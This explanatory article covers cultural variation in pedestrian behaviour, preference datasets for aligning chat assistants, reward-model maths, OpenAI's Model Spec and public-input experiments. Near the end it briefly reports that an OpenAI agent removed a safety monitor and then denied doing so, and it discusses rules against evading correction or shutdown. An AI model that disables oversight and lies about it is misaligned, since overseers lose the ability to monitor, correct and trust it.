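Tsinghua University's ethics board approved both experiments, and the paper describes the 120 participants by age and gender but not by nationality or experience of traffic. Yang and colleagues have not tested the principles in another country, and road behaviour differs a great deal between countries. *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (Pelé, Bellut and colleagues, 2017) analysed a sample of 5,445 crossings filmed at three sites in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya, and found that 41.9 per cent of the French pedestrians crossed against a red light, compared with 2.1 per cent of the Japanese. *Analysis of drivers' performance in response to potential collision* (2017) used video from crosswalks in Beijing and Munich and found significant differences in drivers' decisions to yield.

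A model trained in one country can still be useful in another. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger et al., 2024) used recordings of 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo crossing the same virtual street. Where there was no zebra crossing, the Japanese participants typically waited 12.7 seconds and the Germans 9.5. The researchers then trained a neural network on the German data to predict how large a gap in traffic people would accept. Its predictions for the Japanese participants were nearly as accurate as those of a network trained on the Japanese data, with average errors of 1.05 and 1.04 seconds respectively.

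Predictions of the route people took across the road transferred less well between countries. When the networks used only information available before people stepped off the kerb, the average error for the Japanese participants was 0.67 metres with a network trained in Japan and 0.95 metres with one trained in Germany. The virtual cars drove at a constant speed except at zebra crossings, so the study provides little evidence about how drivers and pedestrians negotiate.

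The three principles probably differ in how well they would apply elsewhere. An outcome that both sides can foresee seems useful anywhere, although the threshold of 5.27 is specific to this game. The second principle doesn't favour either side, because the angles sum to 90 degrees whether the pedestrian yields to the car or the car to the pedestrian. The third principle favours the vehicle. Under it, the vehicle should be assertive because a collision would harm it less, which on a real street means that the person who would be hurt has to give way. Where drivers are expected to stop for pedestrians, an agent that followed this principle would be rude and dangerous.

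Companies that run self-driving cars already have to choose how assertive to make them. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One pedestrian, who had preferred the cars when they strictly followed traffic laws, said that a Waymo waiting at a crosswalk began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. He concluded, correctly, that the company had changed the programming. Pedestrians may have to relearn what to expect from such cars after a software update.

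## Community Alignment: preferences collected in five countries

Companies that build chat assistants ask people what they prefer by having them choose between answers. Community Alignment is a public collection of 233,319 such choices by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Researchers at Meta released it in 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They had found that the answers offered in earlier collections were too similar to reveal many differences in people's values.

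### From choices to rewards

Developers first use the choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a number r for how much people like it. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links these numbers to the probability that someone picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the two rewards are equal, people pick each answer half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they pick A 73 per cent of the time. The developers fit the model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, then train the assistant to give answers with high rewards.

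The formula suits a single person who sometimes wavers. Suppose instead that 60 people out of 100 always prefer A and 40 always prefer B. The reward model has no information about who chose what, only that A won 60 per cent of the time, so

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The gap is small, but an assistant that simply maximises reward will give answer A every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a split of 51 to 49 would have the same effect.

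In practice, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is then

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gave both answers equally often and β is 1, the odds become 1.5, and the assistant gives answer A 60 per cent of the time. With a weaker penalty of 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the assistant gives answer A 98 per cent of the time. The penalty also preserves the starting model's habits. If that model gave answer B four times out of five, a β of 1 leaves A at 27 per cent, although most people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory makes the assistant's answers match the shares in the reward model. In tests on two small models, this reduced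 the mismatch by 29 and 41 per cent.

An assistant that gives each answer in proportion to the share of users who prefer it can satisfy fewer people than one that always gives the most popular answer. If 60 per cent of users prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer B, an assistant that picks at random in those proportions gives users the answer they prefer in 52 per cent of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always giving A would satisfy 60 per cent.

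A comparison also doesn't record how much someone cares. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine an assistant that advises American students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. If 80 per cent of students gain 1 point each from this change, and the other 20 per cent lose 50 because they never find out how they could afford college, the average student is 9.2 points worse off, even though the change won by four votes to one. They add that raters who understand how their votes are counted have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

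More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, write that standard training serves a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. They compare the average satisfaction this achieves with the average that a developer who knew exactly how much each person values each answer could achieve. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3 per cent of cases. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of that developer's average, however many people take part, and the standard method guarantees even less. These guarantees are for the worst case, and real populations may be much easier to serve.

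### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

These problems are worse when few people supply the choices. An influential early collection from Anthropic has about 169,000 comparisons by 115 people, 28 of whom made most of the choices. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) draws on 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Most held six conversations on topics they chose, including some about their values and some about matters that people around them disagree on. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so PRISM contains some information about how strongly they felt.

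No model satisfied a majority. In the sample meant to represent the United States, even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared with three others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group picking one model for everybody. The average rating across the population was higher when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative group of 100 did, but the average among non-white Americans was lower.

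PRISM's participants came from many countries, but most countries had relatively few participants, and all of them spoke English. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 65 per cent were white and more than 40 per cent came from Britain or the United States.

### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang, Milli and colleagues began their work on Community Alignment by surveying 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the five countries (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for a funny toast for an ex-boyfriend's wedding or electronics for a five-year-old niece. Each participant saw 20 requests with four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

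Most of the contrasts came from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who found that two dimensions account for much of the variation in a worldwide survey of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression, which includes personal autonomy and tolerance. An answer scored 1 if it was secular or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. A participant's position on each dimension was the average score of the answers they chose.

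People's positions varied widely in every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and used another model to assess the values in the answers. Nearly all the answers in English were both secular and self-expressive. To measure the gap between people and models, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score of any model on each dimension and found that only 41 per cent of people scored at least that high on both.

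This figure probably overstates the gap, because it leaves out all the times people chose Llama's default answer. People in all five countries chose it more often than the 25 per cent expected from random picks among four answers: Americans 61 per cent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. When the researchers included these choices, people's positions shifted towards self-expression, though many in each country still leaned towards survival values.

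Some of the scatter is also due to chance. About 14 of the 20 requests concerned these two dimensions. If they were split evenly and 61 per cent of the choices drop out, an American's position on each dimension is based on only about three choices. The models' positions are averages over about 21 requests per dimension, so they would vary less even if models were as diverse as people. But chance can't explain why all the models leaned the same way.

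Positions varied widely within each country, but the overall pattern was much the same in all five. This is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are best known for separating countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday requests are less political than the original survey questions, which ask about topics like God and abortion. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers when the request was in Hindi.

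### Answers too similar to reveal a preference

Suppose someone writes to an assistant that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Say that the reward for an answer depends on how much it draws on faith and how warm it is, with weights w and v:

r_A − r_B = w × (faith_A − faith_B) + v × (warmth_A − warmth_B)

If neither answer mentions faith, the first bracket is zero and w drops out. Such comparisons show only whether people like warmth, however many we collect.

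Collections of comparisons often have this gap, because developers usually draw the candidate answers independently from one model or several. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a set of four answers drawn this way included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 per cent of the time. A model that gave a traditional answer to 4 per cent of requests would produce the 15 per cent figure, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. Reaching a 60 per cent chance of including a traditional answer would take 23 independent answers, which is more than people want to compare. Making the model's choice of words more random didn't reliably help, because different wording can express the same values.

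To address this, the researchers had one model write all four answers together, instructing it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because an answer of one kind makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction doesn't name any values, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53 per cent.

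The researchers then tested whether contrasting answers make preferences easier to learn. They took the opening messages from PRISM and used three sets of candidate answers: PRISM's own from 21 models, independent answers from one Llama model, and contrasting answers from the same Llama model. A language model played an annotator who always prefers answers expressing one kind of value, such as traditional values. The researchers trained two assistants on these choices by several methods and measured how often the fine-tuned versions expressed the value better than the originals. With either of the first two sets, the fine-tuned assistants won about half the time, roughly what chance would give. With the contrasting answers, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

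The same language model chose the preferred answers and judged the trained assistants under all three conditions. This makes the comparison between conditions fair, but real annotators are less consistent. The contrasts also depend on a model's predictions of what people with other values would want to read. Eriksson and colleagues found that models underestimate differences between societies, which suggests that some views will still be missing or distorted.

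### The dataset, and a synthetic alternative

To build the dataset, 3,603 paid annotators chose among four answers at each turn of a conversation. In the first turn, three of the answers were deliberately contrasting and the fourth was a default. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44 per cent of them. For each of 2,582 requests, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can measure how much they disagree. The typical annotator took part in 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which gives more information about each person.

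Paying people to compare answers in every country would be very expensive, so for PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues used existing surveys of values, which cover 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents in each of 20 countries. A language model used each person's profile and survey answers to write everyday dilemmas, each with one answer the person would presumably prefer and one they would presumably reject. For someone who put family well ahead of work, for example, the dilemma might be about a job offer in another city.

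| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 2,000 survey respondents |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 | 20 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 | about 500,000 |
| Source of the choices | Participants | Annotators | Language models, based on survey answers |
| Languages | Almost only English | Five | English |

Agarwal and colleagues trained a small Llama model separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Training brought the model closer to country scores from GLOBE, a study of some 17,300 managers, reducing the average error by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). In a blind test, people in India and Japan picked the trained model's answer as more typical of their country just over 70 per cent of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The test didn't measure which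 answer people would rather receive.

The five trained models also differed much less than the five countries, preserving only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' GLOBE scores. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a change common to all five models, such as a move away from American values, rather than from anything specific to India or Japan. Training the models to imitate the preferred answers, without showing them the rejected ones, preserved 30 per cent of the variation.

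PLURAL also reproduces whatever the respondents believed. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable, the dataset contains answers that defend it. Agarwal and colleagues leave developers to decide which of these values an assistant should express.

### Country, income and education

Both Community Alignment and PLURAL sort people by country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, examined how much this reveals about whose values models already reflect. The researchers, at Ghent University, gave ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek the same questions that 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel had answered in the European Social Survey. For each question, they scored the match between a person and a model as

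match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

and averaged the results for each person.

Country alone explained between 7.3 and 27.8 per cent of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. Fifteen other characteristics, including age, education, income and religion, together explained about as much. Together, country and these characteristics explained between 28 and 43 per cent, so even a detailed profile leaves most of the variation unexplained. On average, the models matched richer, better-educated and less religious people more closely. The largest gap between countries was 0.09, between Sweden (the highest) and Bulgaria (the lowest), compared with 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims.

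How much country mattered also depended on the questions. For most of the models, country explained much less when Wightman and colleagues left out opinions on public issues and used only 21 questions about personal values, such as how much respondents identified with a short description of someone. Similarly, in the Meta survey, preferences on everyday requests hardly differed between the five countries. Knowing a user's country may therefore be somewhat useful for answering a question about politics, but of little use for writing a wedding toast. The Ghent team asked the models only in English, so the scores might differ in the respondents' own languages.

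The formula also rewards answers near the middle of the scale. If half the people answer 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answer 5, a model that answers 3 scores 0.6 with every person, even though nobody gave that answer. Two of the ten models tended to choose the middle of the scale. Wightman and colleagues found that this tendency could account for some of the pattern but not for the main results.

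### One answer, several, or a fitted one

Even when its developers know that people disagree, an assistant still has to respond. It can give everyone the same compromise, describe a range of views, or adapt its answer to the person asking.

A compromise is sometimes unavoidable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. Some residents want a broad expansion, some want one with exemptions, and others want no change. An agent that drafts the city's plan has to settle on one version, and the one with exemptions may be what most people can accept. A single answer also treats everyone alike and requires no personal data. Everyone can see it and object to it, and some developers invite public input into the written rules behind such answers. But ordinary training on pooled comparisons favors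 whichever answer wins, so it will find a compromise only if one was among the candidates and did well against the others.

A range of views is more useful to a resident who is still making up their mind, because it leaves the decision to them and the assistant doesn't have to guess which side they are on. Wu and Bodhwani measure such an answer by its coverage, the share of people's actual views that it includes, and its validity, the share of the views in it that people actually hold. If residents hold four positions and the assistant lists five, three of them real, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Both measures are necessary because an assistant could improve its coverage by listing more positions, whether or not anyone holds them. But a range is a poor reply to many everyday requests. Someone who has just lost a parent, for example, probably doesn't want a survey of religious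 and secular attitudes to death.

In a case like that, there is a good argument for fitting the answer to the person. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Giving everyone the same answer, or any random mixture of the two, yields an average value of 1/2, while giving each type its preferred answer yields 1.

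Brodkey, Tamez and Roth also developed a training method for overlapping groups, such as people over 60 and people in Brazil. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For each group, they divided the satisfaction its members would get from the best single choice for that group by the satisfaction they actually got. For the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.28 with a method that ignored groups and 1.08 with theirs, equivalent to about 78 and 93 per cent of the satisfaction from the best single choice.

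The benchmark is still a group average, so a member with unusual tastes may gain nothing. A model can also attribute preferences to the wrong groups without affecting the overall figures. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large group prefer an answer. A model that reverses the two percentages still correctly predicts that half the population prefers it. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing models on questions where groups agree, because a model that invents differences there is producing stereotypes. A user's own past choices are therefore a better basis for tailoring answers than their nationality or religion.

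Past choices can be misleading because people often like to hear that they are right. Suppose someone asks about a business plan and repeatedly picks the more encouraging answer. They may need encouragement, or they may be avoiding bad news, and the reward model treats both cases the same. Kirk and colleagues warn that preferences can go against people's own interests, for example when they want an assistant to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful. One safeguard is to let people's preferences determine an answer's tone, length and emphasis but not its facts. The assistant would then tell every user about the plan's weaknesses, but could do so gently or bluntly depending on their preferences.

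A fitted assistant can also hold people to their earlier preferences. If it infers that someone wants religious comfort and offers only religious answers, that person can never choose a secular one. The faith term then drops out of their comparisons, as it did in the pooled data, and the assistant can't detect that their beliefs have changed. Negatively correlated sampling could help here too. An assistant that occasionally showed two contrasting answers might detect the change, though some people would then see an answer they didn't want at a bad moment.

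## OpenAI's Model Spec: public views and an assistant's written rules

Training on comparisons produces a model that prefers some answers to others, but no text that people can read and dispute. A user who gets a strange answer can't tell whether the developer intended it. Several AI companies therefore publish descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its version the Model Spec and has revised it repeatedly since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec is mainly for people, who can use it to check whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

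Much of the Spec is about whose instructions take priority. OpenAI (2025) distinguishes five levels of authority, and when two instructions conflict, a model should follow the one from the higher level. A developer here is a company that builds its own product on OpenAI's model.

| Level | What it contains | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed limits, such as no help with building weapons of mass destruction | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the Spec |
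| System | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age | OpenAI |
| Developer | Instructions from the company that built the product | OpenAI, and the developer itself |
| User | Requests from the person using it, and defaults such as objectivity | Users and developers, if they say so explicitly |
| Guideline | Defaults such as tone | Users and developers, even by implication |

Suppose a software company builds the scheduling assistant for the Hamburg office on an OpenAI model and restricts it to office calendars. If the project lead asks it to look at a colleague's private calendar, the company's restriction overrides her request. She can change the assistant's tone just by writing tersely, but she has to ask if she wants it to argue one side of a question, because OpenAI thinks truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

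Most of the Spec describes default behaviour, meaning what an assistant does unless told otherwise. Hadfield's objection that the text of a constitution settles little also applies here, and OpenAI accepts much of it. The company compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law, and supplies worked examples. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and would violate the Spec by first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

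The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, usually up to three months ahead of what they actually do. In tests that OpenAI published in 2026, its later GPT-5 models failed to comply with the Spec in roughly one case in seven. The tests use only a few examples for each rule, so they don't measure the failure rate in everyday use.

### Principles written by the public

OpenAI's employees write the Spec, but its rules affect hundreds of millions of people. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment, tried to let the public write such rules directly. Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. They asked roughly 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for an AI model and to propose their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

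The voting platform, Polis, sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and two groups emerged. To find principles that both could accept, the researchers used a score that multiplies the groups' levels of support:

consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 30 per cent in the other scores 0.27, while one with 60 per cent support in both scores 0.36, even though the average support is the same. A large group therefore can't get a principle adopted over a smaller group's opposition.

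The researchers removed duplicates, reworded the statements as instructions and trained a model on them using Constitutional AI. In this method, a model judges its own answers by written principles, and its judgements replace many of the choices people would otherwise make between answers during training. The researchers trained a second model the same way on principles Anthropic had written. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

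The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The result suggests that developers can use public principles without making a model worse, but it doesn't show whether Americans would prefer that model. The public's principles had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents a much longer document that explains the reasons for its guidance and describes the company's own vision of how its model should behave.

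### Ranking answers against the Spec

In August 2025, OpenAI took a less direct approach, described in its *Collective alignment* (2025). It asked about 1,000 people to judge answers rather than propose principles, then looked for places where their judgements conflicted with the Spec. They lived in 19 countries, with about a third of participants in the United States, and came originally from more than 50.

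The researchers first wrote requests on which reasonable people might disagree, such as a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each request, a model generated answers that reflected different opinions about the ideal reply. Participants ranked four answers and explained their ranking. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. Each participant did this for 5 to 20 requests.

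OpenAI then gave a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, the Spec and the same four answers, and told it to rank the answers as the Spec required. This Model Spec Ranker agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

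Four answers form six pairs. If agreement means putting a pair in the same order, random guessing would score 50 per cent, and a score of 80 means that the ranker disagreed with the typical participant on about one pair in five. This is a good score, but the ranker might have agreed with people fairly often without the Spec, because OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced it. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would have shown how much the text contributed.

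Participants disagreed with each other despite the average of 80 per cent. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) contains the criteria from the same exercise, about 15,000 of them for 986 requests, and many conflict. The criteria for the question on basic income include both giving arguments on each side and taking a clear, one-sided stance. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the answer to explain the role of Islam.

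Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). To score an answer, the researchers add up the weights of the criteria it meets:

weight of a criterion = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

They then divide the sum by the highest possible score. A criterion that 16 people rated +6 has a weight of 6 × 2 = 12. A criterion that one person wrote and rated +6 has a weight of 6, because nobody else saw it. The fourth root reduces the effect of the number of raters, but a criterion that only its writer saw still gets less weight than one that many people rated equally highly.

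Hitzig and colleagues also prepared a short list for each request, with at most four criteria that don't conflict. The list for the question about Senegal includes a neutral tone, sourced facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but not the role of Islam. They warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

To check whether the criteria predict preferences, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 who were new to the study, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. The answer with the higher score won slightly more than 60 per cent of individual comparisons. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores matched about 75 per cent of the resulting order. Criteria like these therefore predict a group's combined preferences better than an individual's. The test was quite hard because two of the three answers to each request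 were rewrites of the third.

### From disagreements to proposals

A ranking shows that someone disliked an answer, but not how to change a rule. OpenAI tried two ways of turning rankings into rule changes, both focused on the cases where participants and the ranker disagreed most.

In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations and proposed new wording for the Spec. The ranker then ranked the answers again under each proposal, and the program kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings. OpenAI tried giving the model large batches of conversations, which could reveal broad patterns, and single conversations, which let it consider subtle points. The two approaches produced substantially overlapping proposals.

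In the other version, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or were irrelevant to it. The researcher caught things the automated version missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But one person can't read the explanations of a million participants, and OpenAI hopes to consult many more people than it did in 2025.

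A less obvious weakness of the automated version is that it uses the ranker both to find the problem and to test the solution. If the ranker misreads a sentence in the Spec, the program may change a rule that people were happy with. OpenAI notes that the results can change with the model used as ranker. The researcher-led version depends less on the ranker but more on one person's reading. OpenAI did not ask participants about the finished proposals in either case, which would have been the most direct check.

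OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise the decisions. One adopted change clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience on any topic and about any politician or party. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content", which left it unclear whether the model could write a speech against a particular candidate.

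OpenAI refused a second proposal, to let the model tailor political content to particular readers. Many participants wanted this, but the company considered the risk of large-scale individual targeting too high. It deferred a third proposal, to allow erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported this and OpenAI had no objection in principle, but it wanted to do more work on safeguards first.

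### Consultation or joint rule-making

The exercise gave the public some influence, but it was closer to a consultation than to joint rule-making. Participants judged answers to requests that OpenAI had selected. The requests covered a dozen principles from the Spec that the company thought people might see differently, but not whether a developer's instructions should override a user's. Participants did not review the Spec itself, so they couldn't object to a rule that no request touched on.

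They also had to read English, though they could write their explanations in their own language. Where English is mainly a language of higher education, this requirement selects people who are probably better educated and richer than their neighbours. The models in Wightman and colleagues' study already matched the answers of such people most closely. A farmer in rural Senegal would have had little chance to comment on how an assistant should describe marriage there.

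A co-developed norm is shaped by both the people and the agents that live under it. The Spec partly fits this description. In the automated version, a model drafted and tested wording for the rules that later models would have to follow, while the participants supplied the evidence but never saw the draft. They had less control than the members of the public in Collective Constitutional AI, who wrote the original statements and voted on them.

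One serious reason OpenAI gives for keeping the final decision is that some risks don't show up in single examples. Suppose someone asks for a leaflet about bus fares addressed to the pensioners on her street. A participant who sees only this request will probably, and reasonably, want the model to write it. But a campaign can use the same ability to send a different message to each of a million voters, playing on each voter's fears and making incompatible promises that journalists will find hard to notice. The harm comes from the number of messages, so nobody can see it by judging one. OpenAI's later *Political campaigning restrictions* follows the same reasoning and forbids individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one first.

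The reviewers also asked whether a model could reliably infer what a user intended, and whether the company could put a rule into practice. Participants couldn't know either. These arguments justify expert review, but they don't establish that the company should have the last word. One of the Spec's stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, so the reviewers have interests that the public doesn't share. An outsider who reads that a proposal was too risky can't tell whether the risk was to voters or to the company.

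Publishing the refusals helps because critics can at least dispute the reasons. With little extra effort, OpenAI could also show participants the draft rules and its objections, then ask them again. OpenAI concedes that a process with many automated steps may not be legitimate enough. The Turkana study found that people feel less obliged to help enforce a decision when those who made it skipped the expected procedure.

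### Judging alone and judging together

Another criticism, which OpenAI also makes of its own study, is that participants judged alone and quickly. Someone could favour allowing erotica, for example, without having thought about how to keep it from children. If participants had discussed the requests, they might have reached different conclusions, and perhaps found a rule that both sides of a disagreement could accept.

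There is evidence that a language model can help with this. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions for fair public debate. The system works with small groups:

1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
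2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predictions by a voting rule and shows the group the drafts that do best.
4. The members rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the members choose again.

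More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead, and the mediators were other participants, not professionals. More importantly, groups were less divided after the process than before it. An analysis of the texts showed that successful statements included the minority's objections while respecting the majority's position. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

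The method could produce new criteria, which OpenAI's rankings could not. The short list for the question about Senegal left out the role of Islam. A group that had read both sides might have agreed that an answer should mention religion where it helps to explain the practice, without praising or condemning it. Neither side proposed this rule, so selecting among the existing criteria could not have produced it.

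Still, the evidence comes from British groups discussing British public policy. Groups drawn from 19 countries would have less in common and might agree only on something too vague to help a model, such as "be respectful". The system also didn't check facts or give participants information they lacked. A group would consider the danger of mass political targeting only if a member thought of it or the organisers provided expert evidence, as they do in a citizens' assembly. And because the system selects statements by predicted approval, it could favour smooth wording that hides disagreement.

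In a 2026 essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and several co-authors describe the difficulty as a conflict between three aims: broad participation, serious deliberation and political equality. A survey can reach many people and count them equally, but it doesn't let them deliberate. A traditional assembly does, but only for a few people. Tessler and colleagues think AI mediation could ease the conflict because a system can run many small groups at once. Mediation would improve the quality of public advice on the Spec, but OpenAI could still refuse even a carefully considered proposal.

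### Five values, and judgement where instructions run out

OpenAI published a reorganised Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it did so because models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The new version groups its guidance under five values, with the first as the foundation: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their products within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

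Suppose the project lead in São Paulo writes, "Move the weekly call to Thursday", and that Thursday is a public holiday in Brazil. An assistant that takes the instruction literally moves the call, and half the team misses it. Another assistant assumes she meant Friday and books that instead, although she may have chosen the holiday because the office would be quiet. The revised Spec warns against both mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's objection to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should point out what the person may have overlooked and let them decide. The Spec's own example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. The model may predict the regret, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

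In the assistance game, by contrast, an agent doesn't ask if it is sure enough of what the person wants. Under the Spec, the model should also infer people's goals, but who makes the choice matters as well as how it turns out. This protects people when the model is confident but wrong, but it also means more questions. An assistant that questioned every meeting would be tiresome, so the model still has to judge which oversights are worth mentioning.

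The new section on human oversight shows a similar difference. In the off-switch game, the agent has less reason to accept correction as it grows more certain. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the revised Spec requires the model to remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. This is a standing rule, so the model isn't supposed to decide each time whether deferring is worthwhile. A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour, however. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

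Under other additions, the model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what someone wants, but not generalise too far from them, override the details of a new request or give away private information. If the lead usually declines calls after lunch, the assistant can suggest the morning, but if she asks for three o'clock, it should book that time.

The model should also follow relevant social and professional norms by default. OpenAI can't list the norms of every office and clinic, so the model has to work them out. This is hard for current models. In NormGym, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse when it had to discover a norm than when the researchers stated it. A company that relies on an unusual rule would therefore benefit from writing it down, as many software teams already do for their coding agents.

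OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance to make room for judgement, and the model should now adapt its style more to the user. Some of the old rules had become unnecessary, such as one that told earlier models to show their working in calculations, which newer models learn to do in training. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI also dropped sections such as "love humanity" and "be curious", which he regards as matters of character. He also thinks that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

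Mowshowitz nevertheless finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same order of authority. He contrasts its rules for action with Anthropic's constitution, which puts more emphasis on the model's character. There is no settled view on which works better. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) says that developers have little independent guidance on writing such documents, and lists eight open problems.

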